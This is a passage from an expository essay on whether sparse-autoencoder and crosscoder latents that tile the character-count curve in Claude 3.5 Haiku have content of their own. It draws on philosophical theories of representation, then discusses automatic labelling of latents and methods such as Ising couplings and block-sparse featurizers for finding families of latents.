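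Fodor proposed that a state's mistaken causes depend on its correct ones. Horses trigger the dog state only because dogs do, whereas dogs would trigger it even if horses did not. Neighbouring character counts do not depend on each other in this one-sided way. The latent responds to 34 and 36 characters because the vectors for both counts point partly along its direction, so the theory does not single out 35 as the correct count and its neighbours as mistakes.

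Landau and Keren also stress that a state has many causes along the same path, such as the dog, the light it reflects and the image on the retina. For the latent, these include the number of characters in the line, the number of tokens and early heads' attention to the line break. Those heads estimate the number of characters by multiplying the number of tokens by an average length of about 4 characters, then correcting for unusually long or short tokens. The correction suggests that the vectors represent characters rather than tokens. But this reasoning depends on what the mechanism is for, and informational theories do not include purpose.

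### How later components use the count

Teleosemantic theories, such as Ruth Millikan's and Dretske's later one, hold that a state represents what it has the function of indicating or of helping a system respond to. In the classical versions, the function comes from evolution. Donald Davidson's thought experiment about Swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning creates by accident, challenges these versions, since the copy would have no evolutionary history and so its states would have no content. Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory, in which learning can also supply functions. Training shaped Haiku's weights to improve its predictions, so on Shea's theory the states that help it break lines correctly can have content.

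On these theories, the latent's content depends on what later components do. If the network represented 35 to 55 characters as a range, some later component should respond the same way to every count in that range and differently to counts outside it. Line breaking requires finer distinctions. In a document 50 characters wide, the word "aluminum" fits after 38 characters but not after 45. The latent is active in both cases. Haiku succeeds because its vector represents roughly 38 in one case and roughly 45 in the other.

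Haiku also never computes the latent's activation. The crosscoder's encoder computes it and passes it only to the decoder, which rebuilds the activation vector. If content depends on use, the latent would seem to represent how near the vector is to one place on the curve. The vector, which Haiku does use, represents something about the line.

Other latents in Haiku have a stronger claim to content of their own under these theories. Gurnee and colleagues found "break predictor" latents late in the model, which are active when the likely next word is longer than the space remaining. These latents raise the probability of a line break, and one of them influenced the prediction in the aluminum prompt more than any other latent. They activate according to a distinction the network has to make, between words that fit and words that do not. There is no similar reason for a latent to start at 35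 characters. But break predictors also come in families, so a single one may cover only some of the cases where a word does not fit.

*Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which adapts teleosemantics to AI systems, mentions Fodor's 1990 complaint that functions leave content indeterminate. His example was a frog that catches flies by snapping at small dark things. Nearly all small dark things in the frog's habitat are flies, so its success does not show whether it represents flies or small dark things. In ordinary prose, "characters since the last line break" and "characters since the last place to start counting" are equivalent in the same way. Theories based on use do not settle which of these contents is correct, but they give a reason to prefer either one to "between 35 and 55 characters".

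### Content as a useful description

Other philosophers connect content with the descriptions investigators find useful. Daniel Dennett argued in *Real Patterns* (1991) that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a complete list, even if it gets a few details wrong. The latents meet this criterion, because listing the 150 average vectors in their six-dimensional subspace takes 900 numbers, while describing the ten latents there takes about 130 (six encoder weights, an offset and six decoder coordinates for each).

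A formula for the curve can be shorter still. Gurnee and colleagues found that a sum of simple waves explains at most 10% less of the variance than the best possible choice of dimensions. In suitable coordinates, three such waves require only a period and three amplitudes. The formula loses some accuracy, partly because it does not allow for the wider spacing at low counts. Dennett accepted that the same data could contain several real patterns, with different trade-offs between brevity and accuracy. His test therefore favours the curve for many purposes but does not imply that the latents are unreal.

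Frances Egan, in *How to Think About Mental Content* (2014), separates a computational theory from the contents that theorists attach to it. The theory specifies the mathematical function that a system computes, and the contents are a gloss that relates the function to the task the theorist wants to explain. A boundary head computes a rotation and a dot product, and "characters remaining" is a gloss on the result. "Between 35 and 55 characters" is also a useful gloss on a latent, because Gurnee and colleagues found the boundary heads through latents with descriptions like this. On Egan's view, there is no further fact, independent of who is studying the network, about whether the latent really means this.

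### Equally good tilings

One argument that latents only divide the curve is that other divisions would work just as well. Bhalla et al. and Gerasimov et al. both suggest that this may be why SAEs trained from different seeds disagree. If one dictionary has a latent for 35 to 55 characters and another has one for 38 to 58, and both reconstruct the curve equally well, it seems arbitrary to say that the network represents the first range but not the second.

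A defender of the latents can reply that some tilings recur, as the character-count ranges did in three dictionaries of different sizes. An analogy in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) suggests why recurrence is not enough. If every English word were printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet were cut into ten equal columns, many columns would be duplicates. The same column could help rebuild many words, but it would not be part of what any of them means. Grindrod uses the analogy to show that accurate reconstruction does not make latents parts of meaning. It applies equally to recurrence, since anyone using the same font and cuts would get the same columns.

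The argument from other tilings assumes that the network must divide the curve in only one way. Without that assumption, latents for overlapping ranges could both be correct, since a line of 45 characters is both between 35 and 55 and between 38 and 58. The existence of other tilings would then show only that many ranges are equally good candidates for what the network represents, and it could represent all of them or none.

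Accepting all of them creates a problem for Grindrod, who treats words and latents as points in a network of meanings, linked by similarity. Such a network needs a countable set of points, but there is another direction between any two directions in activation space. He replies that the directions in between are mostly meaningless. We should not expect a meaningful feature halfway between those for salt and air conditioning, or Helen Keller and Jane Goodall. But there is a meaningful count of 50 halfway between latents centred on 45 and 55 characters. Grindrod allows that some meanings are continuous, such as the changing threshold for what counts as "tall", and hue and temperature seem similar. For variables like these, a list of latents cannot include every meaningful direction.

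### Parts of the dictionary and parts of the network

Another objection is that latents belong to the researcher's crosscoder rather than to Haiku, since Haiku would run exactly as it does now if nobody had trained a crosscoder on it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) argues that researchers who do not know the true features cannot verify whether a latent is one of them or a geometric artefact of reconstruction.

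Each latent does have a decoder direction in Haiku's own activation space, though. Neurons and attention heads respond to vectors through dot products, so one of them could respond to exactly this direction. But it could equally respond to any other direction, so the reply needs evidence that some component responds to the latent's direction. One could test whether the weights of later neurons align more closely with the ten decoder directions than with directions halfway between them.

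Some parts of Haiku produce something like a range. Gurnee and colleagues describe a head in the first layer that attends to the previous line break for about the first four tokens of a line. During those tokens, its output pushes the vector towards character counts of 5 to 20 and away from counts of 30 to 80. Afterwards, it pushes towards a count of about 40, adjusted for the lengths of nearby tokens. The lower range makes sense because the line then has at most three tokens besides the line break, which together average about 15 characters and are unlikely to exceed 30. If Haiku represents any range of counts, this output is a better candidate than the latent for 35 to 55, because its limits come from the way the head works.

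Gurnee and colleagues compare the count latents to place cells in the hippocampus, and the latents for characters remaining to boundary cells, which fire at particular distances from a wall. In both comparisons, each unit responds to a limited range that overlaps with those of its neighbours. However, a place cell is a plausible vehicle for content because it is a physical part of the brain that sends signals to other neurons, and destroying it changes what the brain can do. Deleting a latent from the crosscoder leaves Haiku unchanged.

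The parts of a language model that physically correspond to place cells are its neurons, but a single neuron often responds to a mixture of unrelated things. Curve-detector neurons in image models, which Gurnee and colleagues also mention, are a closer artificial equivalent. They are units of the network itself, and each responds to curves in a limited range of orientations, so a trained network can tile a continuous variable without an SAE.

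Even then, a single unit need not have its own content. The cells that receive signals from many place cells might respond only to the overall pattern of those signals. The exact location where one place cell fires would then matter no more than the exact range of one latent.

### The same activation at different counts

A tuning curve that rises and falls has the same height at two places. Suppose, for simplicity, that the latent's activation is highest at 45 characters and falls evenly to zero at 35 and 55:

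$$f_{45}(c) = \max\Big(0,\ 1 - \frac{|c-45|}{10}\Big).$$

The activation is then 0.5 at both 40 and 50 characters. Intensity adds a further ambiguity. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the length of a vector within the count subspace as the model's confidence in its estimate, so an activation of 0.5 could also mean a count of 45 with half the usual confidence. Neighbouring latents with the same shape distinguish the three cases:

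| Case | Latent centred on 35 | Latent centred on 45 | Latent centred on 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 characters, full confidence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 50 characters, full confidence | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 45 characters, half confidence | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

A latent could mean "near 45 characters" by itself even if it needs its neighbours to fix the count, because a statement can have content without settling every question. "The milestone is five kilometres away" is true at two places on a straight road, and a traveller needs a second milestone to know which, but the statement is still true or false by itself. A latent's need for its neighbours therefore doesn't show that only the group represents anything, a view close to the conclusion of Bhalla and colleagues that only the group carries geometric meaning.

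The milestones also show that a coordinate system can be conventional even when the positions it describes are not. Someone chose where to put the milestones, and moving them would change every reading without moving the traveller. If latents are like milestones, each one can have a content, but the network supplies only the position, which is measured from a landmark supplied by the dictionary.

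Gurnee and colleagues call the latents and the curve dual descriptions of the same object. Apart from reconstruction error, the ten activations determine a vector, and the point on the curve nearest that vector gives the count. Computation also has two descriptions, as latents exciting and inhibiting one another and as a transformation of the curve.

This duality relates the whole set of latents to the whole curve, but it does not match each latent with a separate piece of the network's representation. Describing a vector in terms of latents requires a particular dictionary, though every accurate dictionary recovers the same curve. The duality is still useful when nobody knows how to describe the curve. Gurnee and colleagues could study the count geometrically because they knew which variable to measure, and they expect this to be much harder for complicated concepts.

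### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind whom Grindrod cites on composite latents, has criticized a more general assumption that he calls the strong feature hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network computes entirely by operating on directions in activation space, each of which represents one thing a person could understand. If this were true, a large enough catalogue of directions would describe the network completely. Smith accepts the weaker claim that networks represent many things as directions.

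Smith doubts that the world divides naturally into simple features for the directions to match. It is unclear, for example, whether "dog" is simple or a compound of all the breeds. Some variables may make sense only within the procedure that uses them, like a counter of how many times a program has repeated a step. He therefore thinks researchers should work out what a direction means from what the network does with it.

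Smith also borrows Dennett's idea of tacit representation, in which a system knows something without having a state that represents it. A chess program may choose a move after a long search through possible replies, although no part of the program represents why the move is better. If every piece of knowledge needed its own explicit representation, applying that representation would require further knowledge, and so on without end. Smith later came to think that this regress probably refutes the strong feature hypothesis.

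Haiku's boundary heads seem to have tacit knowledge of this kind. A line is near its end when the count is slightly below the width. This rule is implicit in the rotation that the heads' weights perform, and it does not need a latent of its own.

Smith mainly doubts that a catalogue of directions could be complete, which does not show that any particular latent lacks content. Counting an entire curve as a feature, as Olah's account of multidimensional features allows, could also save the hypothesis. Smith concedes that a looser definition of "feature" might do this. But the feature would then be the character-count curve, and the ten latents would only be a way of describing it.

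### Latents that track more than position

Some latents on a curve respond to more than position along it. In Haiku, one of the latents that cover about 20 to 45 characters is more active near the end of a line, so it depends on line width as well as character count. If this latent has any content, that content must therefore include more than the count.

Theories based on use fit this latent better than they fit the latent for 35 to 55 characters, because being near the end of the line helps predict a line break in any document. However, character count and line width could together form a surface, with each latent covering a patch whose limits might be as arbitrary as those of a range on the curve. The crosscoder might also have combined two variables that Haiku keeps separate.

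The latents for the final digit of a year in Llama 3.1 8B avoid more of these difficulties. A latent for years ending in 7 picks out separate years rather than a stretch of the timeline, and because final digits are discrete, it could not be shifted slightly to give an equally good alternative. It responds similarly to 1917 and 1987, but "ends in 7" is true of both, so its content is definite without reference to other latents. The disjunction problem remains, since the latent might represent years ending in 7 or just the token "7".

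The network may also use this category. Feucht and colleagues found that the components that add numbers in the same model have periods of 2, 5 or 10, so they treat numbers with the same final digit alike. Nobody has shown that those components read the directions of the year latents. One could test this by changing only the direction for a final 7 while the model answers a question such as "What year comes four years after 1987?" If the last digit of the answer changed as addition predicts, the latent would correspond to a category that the network uses.

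## What this means for labelling latents one by one

Researchers need to know what a latent responds to before they can use it, whether or not it has content of its own. A dictionary can have millions of latents, so language models write most of the labels, usually one latent at a time. Labelling latents separately causes problems when several of them represent one variable.

### How automatic labelling works

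Steven Bills and colleagues introduced the usual procedure in 2023 for single neurons, and researchers now apply it to latents:

1. They run the model on a large body of text and collect the passages where the latent is most active.
2. They show these passages to a language model, with the latent's activation on each token, and ask for a short description.
3. They give a language model the description and some new passages and ask it to predict the activations. The label's score is how well the predictions match the real values.

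A cheaper version of the last step only asks which passages in a mixed set activate the latent.

*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) labels latents without using a language model to write the labels. Each label lists the five different tokens that activated the latent most strongly in a large set of mathematical text. This method labelled 99% of 131,072 latents, and the rest never fired. Such a list suits a latent that responds to a particular word, but for a character-count latent it would contain whichever words happened to fall at the right place in a line.

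### What the strongest examples leave out

A latent whose activation peaks 45 characters after the last line break and falls evenly to zero at 35 and 55 is within 10% of its maximum only from 44 to 46 characters. The passages that activate it most strongly show the top of this tuning curve, but not how far the curve extends. The count is also hard to see in the passages, because the labelling model would have to try counting characters from the line break, and it could not do so if the excerpt began after that break.

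The score may not reveal the problem. Suppose the label is "text with regular line breaks", and the test mixes passages that activate the latent with random web pages, few of which have regular line breaks. The label would identify the right passages almost perfectly, and would work equally well for a latent that covers 45 to 65 characters. If every test passage had regular line breaks and only the character count varied, the same label would do no better than guessing. A fair test therefore has to include passages that activate the latent's neighbours.

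When Gurnee and colleagues read examples themselves, they saw dozens of latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku that were vaguely about line breaks, but the examples did not make the differences between them obvious. The latents' roles became clear only when the researchers tested them on synthetic text. They suspect that better automatic labels, combined with AI agents, would speed up this work. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes agents that refine and rank several hypotheses about a latent. To work out what the line-break latents do, such an agent would still have to generate a test that varies the character count.

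T-Tech compared position latents in open models with their automatic descriptions. The latents had clear tuning curves, including one in Gemma 2 9B that peaks near 69 characters, but the descriptions often matched this behaviour only partly. T-Tech calls them "often plausible-sounding" and concludes that researchers still need the activation curves to interpret the latents. It doesn't report how many descriptions failed or what standard it used to judge them. It inferred the latents' roles from their average activations on documents wrapped at 150 characters, not from interventions. Some latents might mainly do something else in ordinary text, and their descriptions could be right about that.

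A label can also be accurate and still leave out the variable. Goodfire gives two labels from the temperature family in Llama 3.1 8B: "Cold weather and its effects" and "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments". Both latents fire where their labels suggest, at opposite ends of the temperature curve. But neither label shows that the two latents belong to one scale, or that other latents cover the temperatures in between.

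Labelling latents one by one loses less information when the values are discrete. Experiments by Gupta and colleagues suggest that Llama treats the days of the week as seven states. If so, "Monday" is a good label for a latent that fires on Monday, because it leaves out only Monday's place in the week.

### Relabelling the character-count latents

The alternative is to label the variable once and describe each latent's place in it. The table does this for five of the latents Gurnee and colleagues describe, all of which belong to the variable "characters since the last line break". The separate labels are invented examples of what an automatic procedure might produce, and the peaks are the midpoints of the ranges.

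| Separate label | Range | Peak | Second variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words early in a line | 20–45 | 32 | None |
| Words in documents with long lines | 20–45 | 32 | More active when lines are long |
| Words shortly before a line break | 20–45 | 32 | More active when the line is near its limit |
| Words in the middle of a line | 35–55 | 45 | None reported |
| Words in the middle of a line | 45–65 | 55 | None reported |

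Labelled separately, the last two latents both get a label saying that they fire near the middle of a line, which would be roughly right in a document 100 characters wide. In a document 150 characters wide, the middle of a line is at 75 characters, where neither latent fires. In a document 50 characters wide, both fire near the end of the line. The label is wrong because the latents fire at a fixed character count rather than a relative position in the line, and examples from documents of similar width would not reveal the error.

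The family label predicts that these two ranges stay the same at every width. It also predicts that only the first latent is active at 40 characters, both are active at 50, and only the second is active at 60. The second variable distinguishes the three latents that share a range.

A range and a peak do not fully describe a latent, which might also fire on unrelated text or fail to fire on tokens in its range that have their own latents. This format also only works if the latent covers a single stretch of the variable. A latent in Llama for years ending in 7 would need that description instead of a range.

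The variable in a family label should still apply to another dictionary, even if the ranges change. Bhalla and colleagues measured how well the latents of one type of SAE could be matched with those of another. Decoder directions and activations on random text matched only weakly, but activations on points from a particular manifold matched strongly. A researcher who switched dictionaries could therefore keep the variable and measure the new latents' ranges.

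### Counting latents and the complexity tax

Giving each latent its own label can lead readers to count too many concepts. Ten latents in Haiku describe one variable, the character count. The three that share the range from 20 to 45 characters involve at most one more variable, line width. Readers can also count too few concepts, because a single latent may combine character count and line width.

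The number of latents is a poor measure of how much a model knows about a subject. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) selected 77 latents in an SAE for Mistral 7B by their responses to the names of months, although there are only twelve months and the model represents them around one circle. A subject with fewer latents might be less common in the training text, or vary in a way that takes fewer latents to describe.

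The "complexity tax" that Gurnee and colleagues saw in the boundary head's table of latents also applies to labelling latents one by one. They think latents may give a true description of what a model computes, and they regard any true and understandable description as an achievement. The tax is that someone who stops at such a description understands the computation "in a needlessly complicated way".

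An explanation of why Haiku breaks a line after 42 characters would mention latents for counts near 42 and widths near 50, and an explanation of a break after 95 characters would mention different latents. Both explanations would be accurate, but someone who read them separately might think that Haiku had learned two rules, although the same attention heads compare the same two curves in both cases.

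Working out the geometry needed to replace latents with a curve takes time and requires a known variable. Gurnee and colleagues did this for the counts but relied entirely on latents for the parts of the computation that deal with meaning. They suggest that other kinds of structure, such as hierarchies of features, might simplify the analysis where no curve is available.

### How single latents led to the curve

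The strongest argument for single latents is that Gurnee and colleagues probably would not have found the curve without them. Their early attempt, using only probes and interventions, failed partly because they had not separated the character count from the line width. They also did not expect Haiku to represent the width only at line-break tokens, and they started with probes that test for a variable along a straight line.

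With latents, the researchers did not have to guess any of this in advance. They made an attribution graph, which traces how latents influence one another and the prediction, for a prompt where the next word did not fit on the line. The graph contained separate latents for the current position and the previous line's width. Several position latents were often active at once, at different strengths, which suggested that each represented part of a manifold.

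This is the researchers' account of one project, not a controlled comparison, and a team with a better first guess might have succeeded with probes. T-Tech later found the curves in open models using probes and PCA before it turned to SAEs, but it already knew which variable to look for. Latents seem most useful before anyone knows the variable, when a researcher can use even a vague label such as "something about line breaks" to decide where to look.

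### Ways to find a family

One option is to group latents by their labels. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) converts each label into a vector, so that similar labels lie close together, and arranges them in a map with several levels of detail. This might group the temperature latents, whose labels both concern weather, but it would not reliably group character-count latents whose labels don't mention the count.

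Other methods don't depend on labels. Engels and colleagues found the weekday and month circles by grouping latents with similar decoder directions. Bhalla and colleagues point out that this can miss a family of latents that represent the same manifold. If a few latents capture the whole manifold, their directions may be perpendicular. If many latents tile it, those on distant parts may not have similar directions.

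They compared decoder similarity with four measures of activity on nine latents for colour, weekday and temperature. A good measure should give high values for pairs of latents in the same family and low values for other pairs.

| Measure | What it compares | Did it separate the groups? |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine similarity | The directions of two latents | No |
| Pearson correlation | Whether their activations rise and fall together | No |
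| Pointwise mutual information | How much more often they fire together than chance would predict | Less clearly than the best two |
| Conditional co-activation | How often one fires when the other does | Yes |
| Ising coupling | Whether they fire together or exclude each other, allowing for the other latents | Yes |

Conditional co-activation, which is much simpler to compute, did about as well as the Ising model. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* tests another approach, which links each latent to its nearest neighbours and looks for groups in the resulting graph. This approach recovered groups of language-specific latents more reliably than standard clustering. Languages are separate categories, though, so the result doesn't show how well it would find the parts of a curve.

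### The Ising model

The Ising model comes from physics, where it describes magnets made of many small parts that can each point up or down. Neuroscientists have used it to study which neurons fire together. Bhalla and colleagues apply it to latents by setting $s_i$ to 1 if latent $i$ is active and to −1 if it is silent. The probability of a pattern of activity is then

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

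The number $h_i$ reflects how often latent $i$ fires in general. The coupling $J_{ij}$ reflects how latents $i$ and $j$ are related once the states of all the other latents are known. If $J_{ij}$ is zero, knowing whether one is active gives no further information about the other.

The formula implies that when latent $j$ switches from silent to active, the log-odds that latent $i$ is active change by $4J_{ij}$. A coupling of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and a coupling of −0.5 divides them by the same factor. Mostly positive couplings in a group therefore suggest capture, mostly negative ones suggest tiling, and a mixture suggests dilution.

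Negative couplings are as useful as positive ones for finding a family of latents. A latent for freezing weather and one for hot weather may almost never fire together, yet both represent temperature. Bhalla and colleagues therefore looked for groups of latents with strong couplings of either sign. They then used PCA to check whether each group's activations varied mainly in a few dimensions, as they should if the group describes a manifold.

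Two latents can co-activate just because both tend to fire with a third. The Ising model can remove such indirect links, but it does not necessarily remove links between different variables that occur together in text. For example, latents for January and for cold weather might have a positive coupling even if the language model represents months and temperature on separate curves.

Bhalla and colleagues found an unexpected family of latents for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. The SAE they used had 32,768 latents, which form about 537 million pairs. They present the discovery as evidence that the method can generate hypotheses. Intervening along the proposed curve would show whether the model uses it.

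They call recovering manifolds this way "possible but unreliable". Latents that respond to several manifolds blur the boundaries between groups. The method also works best when the couplings in a group are mostly positive or mostly negative, but the SAEs they trained on Llama were in the dilution regime. They consider it a workaround until researchers have tools that learn manifolds directly.

### Learning groups from the start

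Several methods published in 2026 learn groups of directions during training instead of assembling them afterwards. The block-sparse featurizers of Fel and colleagues divide the directions into blocks of size $b$. In two of the three versions, only the $k$ blocks with the largest activations contribute to the reconstruction:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in S}\ \sum_{j=1}^{b} z_{gj}\, d_{gj},$$

where $S$ is the set of blocks with the $k$ largest values of $\lVert z_g \rVert$. The length of $z_g$ indicates how strongly a concept is present, and its direction indicates the position on the manifold. Rotating the axes within a block changes neither the length nor the reconstruction, so the individual directions have no special status. A label would therefore belong to the whole block.

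These featurizers recovered artificial manifolds much better than an SAE did, and Fel and colleagues also tested them on image models. In DINOv3, they found manifolds for lighting and shadows. Blocks described the model's activations more compactly than single directions did, and the concepts typically had two to four dimensions. In InceptionV1, an older image model, they found that the curve-detector neurons all read from one continuous manifold. A label for that manifold would name orientation as the variable, instead of listing a different curve orientation for each neuron.

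Dalili and Mahdavi apply a similar idea to language models. Their method, SASA, also activates whole groups, and an extra penalty lets each group use only as many dimensions as it needs. They motivate it with a theorem about features that fill a patch of a sphere in $d$ dimensions. If at most $k$ directions can be active and $k < d$, the number needed to keep the error below $\varepsilon$ grows at least as fast as

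$$\varepsilon^{-(d-k)/k}.$$

With $d=3$ and $k=1$, halving the error eventually takes about four times as many directions. Once $k$ reaches $d$, only $d$ directions are needed. The theorem does not cover a curve that twists through six dimensions, like the one for character count, because it does not fill a patch of the sphere.

In Mistral 7B, the researchers selected 8 SASA groups that respond to month names, compared with 77 latents in the standard SAE. The two main groups contributed 67% of the activity across the 8 groups, while the 12 main latents contributed 28% of the activity across the 77 latents. This comparison overstates the simplification somewhat, because a group can contain several directions and a latent has only one. But one group contained the whole circle of months in calendar order, so a researcher could study the circle in one place.

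SASA also reduced absorption in GPT-2 and Mistral. On GPT-2 with matched budgets, a few of its coordinates predicted the members of concept families more accurately than a few SAE latents did, but its reconstructions were worse.

Splitting can return when blocks are too small. The character-count curve needs about six dimensions, so a method limited to four per block would have to divide it between blocks or lose part of it. Reconstruction accuracy alone favours ever larger blocks, which could merge unrelated variables. Fel and colleagues therefore chose the size by how compactly the blocks describe the data.

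Researchers would also have to label blocks differently. The strongest examples show where a concept is most intense, which may be at only a few positions on the manifold. In one of Fel and colleagues' images, a single block covers a rabbit's face, with the nose and eyes in different regions of the block. To label such a block, the language model would need examples from each region and have to describe what changes between regions.
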